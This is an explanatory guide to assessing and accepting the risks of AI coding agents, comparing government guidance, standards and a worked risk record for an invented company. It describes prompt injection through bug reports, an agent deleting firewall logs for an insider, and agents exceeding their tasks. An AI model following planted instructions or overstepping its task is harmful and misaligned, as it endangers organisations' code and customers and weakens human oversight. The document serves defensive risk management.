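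### The six-agency guidance

Government agencies, which have no product to defend, give stricter advice than vendors. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The UK centre, the NCSC, had issued its warning about prompt injection five months earlier.

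Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider doesn't need to exploit a technical flaw, because the agent's permissions already allow it to delete the logs.

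Organisations should also state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The agencies explain that when several agents contribute to a bad outcome, scattered logs and opaque reasoning can make it hard to tell which decision caused it. If an organisation has already named an owner, it at least knows who must answer for the result.

The people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. According to Dataconomy, Antigravity's default mode at launch let the agent decide when to ask. The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as making outgoing network connections or deleting critical records. They also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages and withdrawing it after failures.

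The guidance's most restrictive recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It defines neither term, and other passages suggest a looser rule. The conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, and another recommendation calls for both agreement among several agents and human approval before high-stakes actions, a procedure that would rarely be needed if agents did only low-risk work.

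The limit can therefore mean a ceiling or a starting point. The second reading fits the whole document better, but a cautious government department would probably follow the sentence as written. The guidance is advisory, so a private company can depart from it, but may have to explain why after an incident.

### Anthropic's case against waiting

Eleven weeks later, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, wrote that "Waiting for zero risk means waiting forever." Clinton argues that refusing to approve agents has its own risks, because employees then connect them without permission, and the security team has no record of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. Clinton also argues that approving agents without controls leads to incidents, and therefore wants security chiefs to make the risk "legible and bounded" so that the organisation can accept it deliberately.

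Anthropic's security team asks four questions about each proposed use:

- What content does the agent read that an attacker could have written or changed?
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- How much damage could it do if it acted against the organisation's interests?
- Can the security team distinguish its actions from a user's?

The team then grants the narrowest access that still lets the agent do the job. It starts with a small group of users and expands access after watching the logs.

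The agencies never ask for zero risk, so the slogan doesn't answer them. Both sides want narrow permissions, gradual roll-out, human approval for irreversible actions and human accountability. They disagree about sensitive work. Clinton would approve it once controls limit the possible damage, while on a strict reading the agencies would keep agents away from it until the controls and the methods for testing them improve.

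Clinton, who works for a company that sells agents, offers no figures on unauthorised use. The claim is still plausible, since many developers already bypass Claude Code's permission checks.

One of Clinton's rules is too permissive. If an agent reads nothing that an attacker could have written, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk "near zero" and advises moving quickly. But the agents that Qu and colleagues tested did more than harmless requests called for, without any attacker involved, and Anthropic's incident-response agent was reading only internal material when it turned to another agent for a fix. The agencies assume unexpected behaviour, which covers both cases. Clinton's questions do, however, help a team distinguish one proposed use from another, which an undefined limit of "low-risk" does not.

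### What each position means for a private codebase

Suppose a company keeps its billing software in a private repository and a developer wants an agent to write tests for a function that formats dates. The task is low-risk, but an agent with the repository open can also read the surrounding code, which may be sensitive. Under the strict reading of the guidance, the team would have to copy the function into a separate repository or use agents only on code whose exposure it could accept, such as simple internal tools. The limit would apply even in the self-hosted configuration, since the code would be just as sensitive.

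Using Clinton's questions, the team would start from the whole repository. The agent reads third-party libraries and perhaps customers' bug reports, so an attacker could reach it. The agent also edits files and runs commands as the developer, so it could damage anything the developer's accounts can change. The team would limit the possible damage, for example by giving the agent a test database with invented data, credentials for a single branch and no access to unlisted hosts. If the logs also separate the agent's actions from the developer's, then under Clinton's approach the team could let the agent work on the billing code itself.

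The team would also need to decide who is accountable for unattended work. Clinton holds the person at the keyboard accountable for an agent that uses that person's credentials. Accountability becomes unclear when an agent uses someone's access in systems that the person isn't watching. This could easily happen in a cloud session that a developer starts before going home, so the team should follow the agencies' advice and name an owner before allowing such sessions.

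For most commercial code, Clinton's approach is more workable, because the strict limit would exclude much of the code that professional developers write. Teams should still assume, as the agencies do, that the agent may behave unexpectedly, and make sure they can undo whatever it does. The strict limit makes more sense for a repository that contains patients' records or the design of a power station's control system, because a backup can't undo a leak, and much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

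## Who may accept the risk and what the record must contain

Once a company has decided which work to give a coding agent, it must choose whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each remaining risk. *ISO 27001 risk assessment and treatment* (2022), a guide from Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), illustrates these responses with a building that might burn down. The owner could rebuild it in a material that doesn't burn, install sprinklers, buy fire insurance, or accept that a fire may destroy it.

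Suppose a company worries that a hijacked agent could leak the source code of its billing software. It can avoid the risk by keeping agents out of that repository, or reduce it by blocking connections to unlisted hosts. It can also transfer some of the cost to an insurer or a vendor. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its blog post *Balancing speed and safety* that it indemnifies subscribers to its coding agent Kiro for intellectual property claims. But payment can't make leaked code secret again, and the US standards agency NIST stresses in *Special Publication 800-39* that transferring a risk reduces neither the likelihood of harm nor the harm itself.

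Organisations often combine these responses over time. A team might accept a long allowlist during an urgent two-day migration, then remove the extra hosts and set up an internal package server so that it doesn't need them again.

NIST considers acceptance appropriate when a risk is within the organisation's tolerance, meaning the level of risk it is willing to carry in pursuit of its goals. It also recognises that an organisation may accept a higher risk for a compelling reason. DEWR suggests that acceptance may be appropriate if reducing the risk would cost more than the damage. This test works less well for an agent that can read customers' records than for a building the company owns, because the customers would bear much of the damage.

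### Who has the authority

A developer who lets an agent run a risky command works faster, but colleagues and customers may suffer most of any loss. Someone who can weigh the benefit against the possible loss, and who has the authority to refuse, should therefore decide whether to accept the risk.

US federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), under which a senior official called the authorising official decides whether to accept a system's risk. The system's owner first assembles a package with the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a plan for fixing known weaknesses. A representative can help analyse the package, but the authorising official cannot delegate the decision to accept the risk. NIST also expects officials to apply the organisation's risk tolerance instead of their own.

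An accepted weakness stays in the assessment report, and the agency monitors it for changes. The official can withdraw the authorisation, for example if the agency stops monitoring the system properly.

For shared cloud services, NIST has a shorter procedure called an authorisation to use. The customer agency reviews the package another organisation has produced, considers the package's age and whether its own environment differs, and accepts the risk to its own information. This is possible only if a federal body has already authorised the service. A private company could take a similar approach to the cloud configuration, using the vendor's audit reports for the machines the vendor runs, but it would still have to accept the risk to its own code.

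Many private companies follow ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023), has the same text. Under clause 6.1.2, the organisation sets criteria for accepting risks and identifies the risk owners. Under clause 6.1.3, it has those owners approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

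If an organisation has several risk owners, the head of infrastructure could accept the risk that an agent damages a test database, while the head of a product accepts the risk that the product's source code leaks. Each knows the likely loss better than a distant executive would. However, several owners might each accept a modest risk without anyone judging the total. NIST's single official is in a better position to judge it.

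ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, requires "designated management" to approve the acceptance of residual AI risks (Bureau of Indian Standards, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001*, 2023). It also requires organisations to assess how the AI system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals and society, which would include people like the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

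| Standard | Who accepts residual risk | What the organisation must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The authorising official | Record the decision, its conditions, an end date or review frequency, and any events that trigger a review | How much risk is acceptable and how long an authorisation lasts |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The risk owners | Set acceptance criteria, document the process, and reassess at planned intervals and when significant changes occur | The owners' seniority, the format of the record and whether an acceptance expires |
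| ISO/IEC 42001 | Designated management | Assess consequences for individuals and society as well as for the organisation | Which managers to designate and how much risk they may accept |

A company using either ISO standard therefore has to choose the right person itself. That person should be able to stop the agent, pay for a better control and answer for the loss. Few developers can do all of this. The head of one product may not be senior enough either, because an agent on a laptop can often read files from several projects. The company then needs an owner with authority over all of them, or settings that keep the projects apart.

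### The fields of an acceptance record

None of the three standards supplies a ready-made form for a coding agent. A useful record needs at least these eight fields:

| Field | What to write for a coding agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk statement | The cause, the event and the resulting loss | Lets the owner understand what could happen |
| Configuration and version | Product, version, model, account type, sandbox settings, allowed hosts and connectors | Limits the acceptance to the set-up that the team assessed |
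| Controls | Each control, who maintains it and how the team tested it | Lets a reviewer check that the controls still work |
| Inherent and residual rating | The level of risk before and after the controls, with the evidence | Shows how much the decision depends on the controls |
| Reason | The benefit, the alternatives considered and why the team rejected them | Lets a later reviewer judge whether the decision still makes sense |
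| Owner | Name, role, source of authority and date of the decision | Makes one person answerable |
| Expiry date | The day on which permission ends unless the owner renews it | Stops a temporary decision from becoming permanent |
| Reopening events | Changes that require an early review, and who watches for them | Catches changes before the expiry date |

"Prompt injection" is too vague for a risk statement because it names a method of attack but not the loss it could cause. A better statement would be: "Hidden text in a public bug report could make the agent upload our source code to an attacker's account on an allowed host." An owner can judge how bad that would be, and an engineer can check whether any allowed host accepts such uploads.

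The configuration field needs more detail than a product name. NIST suggests that system descriptions include the version, network connection rules, information flow and users' access rights, among other details. A coding agent's record should also name the model and the account type, which can determine how long the provider keeps the code. The easiest way to record the settings is to attach a copy of the settings file that administrators enforce.

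Recording an exact version is difficult in practice because vendors update coding agents often. If the owner had to sign for every release, they would soon approve them without much thought, as developers do with permission prompts. But without any new signatures, the record would eventually describe software that nobody runs. NIST lets organisations decide how formally an official must acknowledge that an acceptance continues. A security engineer could therefore read the release notes, log routine updates and refer an update to the owner only if it affects a recorded control. In November, for example, the owner should have heard that Claude Code could now turn on mods without asking.

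For each control, the record should state whether administrators enforce it or developers can switch it off. An acceptance that assumes a working sandbox means little if Claude Code can still run commands when the sandbox fails to start. The record also needs both the inherent and residual ratings, because if the sandbox stops working, the risk moves back towards the inherent rating, and the owner should already know how high that is.

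NIST allows an agency to drop the end date once it has completed a full initial review and set up monitoring that is rigorous and frequent enough for it to reconsider the risk continually. A company that can't yet tell its agents' actions from its developers' is far from meeting the monitoring condition, so it should set an end date.

The list of reopening events should be specific enough for someone to notice when one happens, so "significant change" is too vague. For a coding agent, the list could include a new model, a new connector or allowed host, a change in how long the provider keeps data, customer records being added to the repository, and the risk owner leaving.

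### Register entries and policy exceptions

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, including those it is still reducing. NIST describes adding priorities, chosen responses and projected costs to a cybersecurity register so managers can see risks across the organisation. An analyst can type "accept" in the response column without agreement from anyone with authority. The register entry should therefore link to the acceptance record, which contains the owner's decision and its conditions.

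A policy exception is permission to break a particular rule. AWS recommends blocking the release of code when a security scan finds a serious flaw, and requires documented approval for any exception. The person who approves an exception is often the one who maintains the policy, and may not own the risk.

A team may need a risk acceptance, a policy exception or both. An agent that complies with every company policy can still follow a planted instruction, so that risk needs an acceptance but no exception. A team might need only an exception to use an unapproved code editor for a public demonstration, because little could go wrong. A team that wants to use the cloud configuration needs both if company policy forbids sending source code to outside firms.

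### Using Anthropic's four questions

The four questions that Anthropic's security team asks about an agent can supply much of the record. Clinton gives the team's original answers for its incident-response agent:

| Question | Anthropic's answer | Fields it helps to fill |
|---|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it read? | None, only the company's own logs and internal chat | Risk statement |
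| What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? | Read widely, but write only chat messages and new documents, through its own service account | Configuration and controls |
| How much damage could it do? | Post mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel | Inherent and residual rating |
| Can the team observe it? | Yes, every action reaches the security monitoring system | Controls and reopening events |

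The first answer may have been too optimistic, because logs from a public service often contain text that outsiders sent, such as a web address or the contents of a failed request. Unless Anthropic filters this text out, an outsider could place an instruction in the logs. Clinton advises organisations to write down what they count as untrusted content, and that list should include logs that record outside requests.

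The third answer went out of date when the newer model prompted another agent to write a fix. Clinton now describes the worst outcome as a code change that contains a line from the production logs. That description also seems too narrow, because the change could contain a security flaw that the human reviewer misses. If the record had listed a new model as a reopening event, the team would have had to reconsider both answers when it upgraded.

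Clinton also warns that reviewing the risk register quarterly is too slow if systems change faster than the organisation can document new risks. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, recommends reassessing AI coding tools every quarter, partly to catch changes in vendors' retention terms. A team that reviewed its register on 1 October and 1 January might not learn of the 9 November change to Claude Code's mods until 53 days after it happened.

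The two recommendations are compatible if the quarterly review is a backstop for reviews triggered by events. It can catch slow changes that no single event reveals, such as an allowlist that has grown by one host a week. NIST's framework similarly combines scheduled reviews with immediate ones after specified events.

Clinton suggests automating updates to the register, perhaps with an agent. Anthropic's compliance teams already use agents to read vendors' questionnaire answers and notices about new subcontractors. Outsiders write those documents, so an agent that reads them also needs an assessment. The agent can recommend a new rating, but Clinton leaves accepting a risk to people with the authority to do so.

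### What published assessments cover

Completed acceptance records for coding agents are hard to find, partly because they describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. NIST tells agencies to protect such details in their authorisation packages. Most published material is advice, templates and privacy assessments, and little of it covers both prompt injection and the code sent to the provider.

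AWS comes closest to a ready-made list of risks for coding agents. It describes seven, ordered by severity:

1. Prompt and context injection
2. Accidental disclosure of data and overly permissive configurations
3. Uncontrolled changes that reach production
4. Supply chain risks, such as outdated or invented packages
5. Uncontrolled access to outside systems
6. Incorrect code
7. Changes beyond the task

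AWS recommends countering injection by separating the agent that reads outside content from the one that takes trusted actions. Its seven risks don't include the routine transfer of code to the model provider. The second risk mainly concerns what the agent writes, such as a password placed directly in code. AWS gives a treatment for each risk but doesn't rate the risk that remains after treatment, so a team that copied the list into its records would still have to do that itself.

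ISACA covers both risks, giving as examples a code comment with hidden instructions and three leaks at Samsung within 20 days of the company allowing staff to use ChatGPT. ISACA separates tools that staff can use freely on public code, tools that touch internal code and need monitoring, and tools that the organisation should block. But one product can belong in different groups depending on how a team sets it up. Claude Code on a personal plan that allows training carries a very different risk from Claude Code under an enterprise agreement, so the organisation should classify configurations instead of product names.

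The University of Illinois' *Security and Privacy Resources for GitHub Copilot* tells users to provide only essential information and to avoid disclosing high-risk, sensitive and internal data. This is sensible for a tool that receives only what a person types or selects. An agent chooses many of the files it reads, so users would also need rules limiting which files it can read to follow this advice reliably. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, by contrast, explains which parts of the agent its sandbox does not cover.

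The most detailed public assessment in Europe concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant rather than a coding agent. In December 2024, SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch schools and universities, published a data protection impact assessment that found four high risks. In September 2025, after negotiations with Microsoft, SURF lowered two of them to medium, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025).

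Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the update, says each institution must decide which tasks it can allow without unacceptable risks to personal data. Institutions should also write clear policies, block the assistant's access to the Bing search engine and monitor the quality of its work. SURF asks them to share complaints about inaccurate personal data, which could reveal problems that no single institution would notice. A large company could divide the work in the same way, with a central team assessing the coding agent and each product's risk owner deciding where to use it.

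Vendors also publish documents that customers can use as evidence. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) is a template for public bodies that use the same office assistant, based broadly on a sample from Ireland's data protection authority. GitHub reports in its *Trust Center* that it has completed a responsible AI impact assessment and security and privacy reviews of its AI products. But the vendor doesn't know what is in a customer's repository or which settings its developers have changed, so the customer has to assess those itself.

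### Risks that an organisation cannot accept alone

The law can take the decision away from the owner, particularly when other people would suffer the harm. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Using an agent to debug a hospital's software with a copy of its patient database would probably require an assessment, but using one to edit a calculator app normally would not.

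Under the usual reading of Article 36, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing if the assessment shows a high residual risk. The article itself refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which, read literally, could cover every high inherent risk. The usual reading relies on the regulation's introductory recitals, which refer to a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce by appropriate measures, given the available technology and the cost.

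If the authority believes the processing would break the regulation, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more for complex cases. It can also prohibit the processing. A risk owner's signature doesn't replace this consultation, however senior the owner. Self-hosting doesn't remove the duty to consult, because the organisation is still processing the data, but replacing the patient records with invented ones usually would.

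The rating in a GDPR assessment measures harm to the people whose data is involved. A leak of 50 patients' records might cost a large hospital group little but seriously harm the patients. A company that uses one scale for harm to itself and harm to those people could therefore record a low risk where the law requires a high one.

Contracts can also limit which risks an organisation may accept. Suppose a software firm has promised a customer that it won't share the customer's code with any other company. The offline, allowlisted and cloud configurations would all break this promise, even with zero data retention, because the model provider still receives the code. The firm would have to get the customer's agreement, host the model itself or keep agents away from that code.

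Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a firm that processes personal data on a customer's behalf also needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another company to process that data. A model provider would normally count as such a company. The customer may already have given general permission in the contract, but the firm must still announce new providers so that the customer can object.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. Some risk may remain, but a provider can't treat a danger to the public as acceptable merely because its own losses would be small.

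As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in its Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Providers can check the current consolidated text for the dates that apply.

Article 9 rarely covers coding agents because writing software is not one of the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The duty also falls on the provider of a high-risk system, not on every company that uses one. A coding agent could still fall under the Act if an employer used it to evaluate developers' performance, because Annex III covers the evaluation of workers.

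A team may also use an ordinary coding agent to build a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 9 then applies to the finished software, and its provider has to deal with any relevant flaws the agent introduced. The team's internal acceptance of the coding agent's risks would not satisfy that duty, because it covers a different system and probably leaves out the risks to applicants.

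## A worked risk acceptance record for one team

Pennick is an invented company with 40 developers who write billing software, and its people, dates, ratings and costs are also invented. Its private repository contains no customer records, and its contracts let it send code to a model provider, so Pennick can accept the remaining risks itself.

The developers use Claude Code in the allowlisted configuration, with a model on Anthropic's servers. The record begins with the facts that apply to every entry:

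| Field | Pennick's record |
|---|---|
| Product and model | Claude Code, at the version named in the attached settings file, with Claude Opus 5 |
| Account | Enterprise plan, with no training on Pennick's data and 30-day storage |
| Sandbox | On. Claude Code exits if the sandbox can't start, never retries a command outside it, and can't read folders that hold keys |
| Allowed hosts | github.com, registry.npmjs.org and pypi.org. Auto mode's reviewing model decides on any other host |
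| Connectors | The issue tracker, where customers post bug reports |
| Reason | Agents need to install libraries, which rules out the offline configuration. Self-hosting would cost more and mean a weaker model |
| Date signed | 1 December 2026 |

### The six entries

NIST's guide to filling in a risk register, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), recommends describing each risk as a cause and its effects. Pennick uses three columns, so a missing part leaves a visible gap.

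| Entry | Cause | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | An outsider hides instructions in a bug report | The agent weakens a login check and a developer merges the change | An attacker reads customers' invoices |
| 2. Permitted destinations | An outsider hides instructions in a bug report, and anybody can open an account on github.com | The agent uploads the source code to the outsider's account | Pennick pays for an investigation and loses customers |
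| 3. Model provider | Anthropic stores Pennick's prompts for 30 days | An intruder copies the stored prompts | Outsiders obtain parts of the source code |
| 4. Approval gate | The agent does more than the developer asked, and the reviewing model allows it | The agent overwrites a shared branch | The team loses several days of work |
| 5. Sandbox faults | A defect lets a command run outside the sandbox | Hostile code runs with a developer's full access | An intruder reaches the test servers, and Pennick rebuilds laptops |
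| 6. Work handed over | The agent writes working code without an access check | A reviewer misses the flaw and Pennick releases it | One customer sees another's invoices |

The second half of the record lists the controls and the decision. Each rating combines the chance that the event happens within a year with the size of the loss.

| Entry | Controls | Before controls | Residual rating | Owner | Expires |
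|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A second developer reviews every change, and the security team approves changes to login code | 0.2–1%, catastrophic: medium | Under 0.2%, catastrophic: medium | M. Farrant, head of engineering | 1 June 2027 |
| 2 | Allowlist, and no access to folders that hold keys | 0.2–1%, catastrophic: medium | 0.2–1%, significant: medium | M. Farrant | 1 June 2027 |
| 3 | Compulsory company login, and no real passwords or customer data in the project | 0.2–1%, catastrophic: medium | Under 0.2%, significant: medium | M. Farrant | 1 June 2027 |
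| 4 | Written limits on what agents may change, a protected main branch and nightly backups | Over 25%, moderate: high | 5–25%, minor: medium | J. Teale, head of infrastructure | 1 June 2027 |
| 5 | Updates within three days, monitoring software on laptops and short-lived keys | 5–25%, significant: high | 1–5%, moderate: medium | J. Teale | 1 June 2027 |
| 6 | Security scans and human review | Over 25%, significant: high | 5–25%, significant: high | D. Hollis, chief technology officer | 1 March 2027 |

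Under the board's risk policy, department heads can accept low and medium risks. Only Hollis can accept a high risk, for up to three months.

In the third entry, the transfer of code to Anthropic is certain, so the percentage refers only to theft from Anthropic's storage. The sixth entry has the highest residual rating, although it involves no attacker until after release. Hollis accepts it for three months while the team writes tests that check who can see which invoice. AWS advises having a different model from the one that wrote the code check it before a human does, and treating human review as a secondary control because reviewers also miss things.

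### Weak and sound wording

A careless register might cover the first risk in just a few words. The table sets that version beside Pennick's.

| Part | Weak entry | Sound entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Prompt injection | Hidden text in a bug report makes the agent weaken a login check, a developer merges the change, and an attacker reads customers' invoices |
| Controls | Mitigated by sandbox | A second developer reviews every change, and the security team approves changes to login code. The sandbox does not prevent this event |
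| Residual rating | Low | Under 0.2% a year, catastrophic: medium |
| Owner and expiry | None | M. Farrant, 1 June 2027 |

The weak entry is wrong about the control, because a sandbox lets the agent edit the project and so can't stop a bad edit to the login check. A sandbox can limit other results of an injection, such as the theft of files, but how well depends on which hosts the agent can reach and which folders it can read. The weak entry leaves out both.

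"Mitigated" also doesn't specify whether the control makes the loss rarer or smaller, and a reader who sees only that word may assume that the risk has gone. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) separates loss prevention controls, which reduce how often losses occur, from loss mitigation controls, which reduce their size. Pennick's code review is a loss prevention control, and its short-lived keys are a loss mitigation control.

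Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, says every risk statement should name at least the source, the event, the assets at risk and the consequences. Talbot calls a one-word risk such as "sabotage" a bundle of risks that no method can rate. The same applies to "prompt injection". The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* similarly recommends building each scenario around a loss event.

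### The theft of source code on a grid

Pennick rates all six entries on a grid. The likelihood bands are from the UK's National Risk Register, and the impact labels come from elsewhere in the UK government. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues used both in experiments reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021). The dollar limits are Pennick's own.

| Chance in one year | Limited: under $10,000 | Minor: $10,000–50,000 | Moderate: $50,000–250,000 | Significant: $250,000–1.25 million | Catastrophic: over $1.25 million |
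|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25% | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| 5–25% | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 1–5% | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| 0.2–1% | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Under 0.2% | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

For the second entry, Pennick's best estimate is a 0.4% chance each year of a theft that costs $500,000, so the grid gives medium.

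### The same theft as a yearly loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) expresses risk as an amount of money instead of a colour or word. *The FAIR Risk Ontology*, a textbook chapter, defines its main terms. Threat event frequency is how often something happens that could cause the loss, and vulnerability is the chance that it does. Multiplying them gives the loss event frequency, and multiplying that by the size of a loss gives the yearly loss.

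| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year in which agents read outsiders' text | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Count from Pennick's logs: 500 per developer |
| Share of those tasks with text planted to steal data | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Guess |
| Chance that the agent follows the text | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% | Middle value measured by Anthropic for Opus 5; range guessed |
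| Chance that the source code then gets out through an allowed host | 25% | 50% | 100% | Guess |
| Cost of one theft | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | Guess |

With the middle values, the calculation is:

- Threat event frequency: 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 a year
- Vulnerability: 0.4% × 50% = 0.2%
- Loss event frequency: 2 × 0.2% = 0.004 a year, or one theft in 250 years
- Yearly loss: 0.004 × $500,000 = $2,000

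Even the measured input involves a guess, because Pennick is assuming that a benchmark rate applies to real bug reports.

Multiplying all the low values gives $2 a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives $2 million. Either extreme would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction, so the range is too wide to be useful. Analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation instead, drawing a random value for each input many thousands of times and recording the results.

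Here a formula gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the inputs are independent and that each follows a lognormal distribution, which spreads evenly in ratios around its middle value. The four uncertain inputs could be wrong by factors of 10, 10, 2 and 5, whose base-10 logarithms are 1, 1, 0.30 and 0.70. The logarithm of the combined factor is

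√(1² + 1² + 0.30² + 0.70²) ≈ 1.61,

which makes the factor about 40. The 90% range for the yearly loss is therefore roughly $50 to $80,000.

The average is about $25,000, much higher than the middle value, because a few very costly possibilities raise it. (For a lognormal distribution, the average is the middle value times e^(*s*²/2). Here *s*, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, is about 2.25.) Pennick will most likely lose nothing next year but could lose $500,000 or more, so neither figure is a forecast for that year. Farrant therefore needs to know the possible cost of a single theft as well as the yearly loss.

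Pennick should also be careful when adding up its entries. According to Kovrr's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 Into Expected Loss* (2026), a list that mixes causes with outcomes overstates the total. If Pennick had entered "prompt injection", "data leak" and "approval failure" as three risks, each with the full cost of a theft, it would have counted one theft three times.

### Cox's criticism of grids

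Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed grids like Pennick's mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating. On Pennick's grid, a 0.3% chance of losing $60,000 and a 4% chance of losing $1 million are both medium, although the expected yearly losses are $180 and $40,000.

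A grid can also put two risks in the wrong order. A 0.9% chance of losing $45,000 is low on Pennick's grid, yet its expected yearly loss of $405 is more than twice that of the $180 risk rated medium. According to Cox, grids can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that this pattern is quite common. The pattern probably holds for coding agents, which often make small mistakes but rarely leak a whole code base.

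Cox's third criticism is that the ratings can't guide spending on controls. Pennick guesses that without controls, every hijacked agent could get data out, and that a thief who also took the keys would cost it $2 million. The yearly loss would then be 2 × 0.4% × $2 million = $16,000. The controls reduce that to $2,000, but the grid rates the risk medium with or without them.

Finally, Cox argues that ratings depend on subjective judgement, so two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways. The 90% range for the chance of a theft runs from about 0.01% to 11% a year. With a cost between $100,000 and $2.5 million, a colleague using Pennick's ranges could defend a rating of low, medium or high.

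*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing grids with fully quantitative methods. Talbot replies that Cox concluded only that people should use grids "with caution" and explain the judgements behind them. Talbot also argues that critics test badly designed grids on vague risks, and that competent users leave spending decisions to a later stage. Five of Pennick's six residual ratings are medium, but Talbot considers such clustering natural, because organisations fix the worst risks and don't record trivial ones.

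Talbot is right that no method would work on vague risks, but Pennick's examples involve precise risks and still go wrong. Talbot also notes that many successful organisations use grids, but this is weak evidence because they might have done as well without them.

In two experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people understand grids. Grids were not always better than a short paragraph of text. People understood them better when the labels rose as steeply as the risks, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The researchers also note that most published criticism concerns the mathematics of grids with numerical scales. Pennick's grid has numbers on both axes, so this criticism applies to it.

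Grids are still useful for quickly directing attention to the most significant issues, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes. Pennick can reasonably use its grid to decide who must sign an entry and how soon the acceptance expires, but should use the loss range to decide whether a control is worth its price. It could also mark each risk on the grid as a rectangle covering the plausible range instead of a single point. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews several ways to show this kind of uncertainty.

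### Estimating losses without data

The loss range is also weak, because nobody has good data on how often such thefts happen. Quinn and colleagues warn that without supporting data, misguided methods of analysis are "little more than a guess". *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that estimates of likelihood remain largely qualitative even for ordinary cyberattacks. For agents, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that no systematic history of insurance claims exists yet.

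*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) answers that cyber insurance developed before insurers had much claims data, using scenarios, stress tests and limits on exposure to related risks. This is a good reason to make estimates, but it reassures Pennick less than it would an insurer, which can correct its prices after seeing claims from thousands of customers. If Pennick's estimate of 0.4% a year is right, it would wait about 250 years for one theft, so it will never learn from its own losses whether the estimate was too low.

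The size of a loss is easier to estimate than its frequency. Stolen source code costs a company about the same whether an agent or an employee leaked it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests extrapolating from the costs of similar incidents that did not involve AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* also uses outside loss records to check the size of losses, but not to estimate how often agents cause them.

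To estimate frequency, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi process, a structured way of collecting and revising experts' estimates. Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the result is but adds no information about how often attacks happen, so *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) claims too much when it says that simulation can compensate for scarce data.

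*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how common planted instructions are on web pages, and Google searched the public web for known injection patterns. Pennick can't directly adopt a rate from the web, because its agents mostly read bug reports and library documentation. It could scan its own issue tracker for planted text, which would improve one of its two most uncertain inputs.

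That uncertainty can change a decision. Suppose a proxy that checks which GitHub account receives an upload costs $15,000 a year. It pays for itself if it prevents more than 60% of the average loss of $25,000, but it can never pay for itself if the loss is taken to be the middle value of $2,000. The average is the right figure for a company that can survive a $2.5 million theft, and a company that could not survive one should be willing to pay more. Farrant can use this arithmetic to see which guess the decision depends on, which a rating of "medium" would not show, although the arithmetic doesn't settle the decision.

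### An entry the owner should refuse

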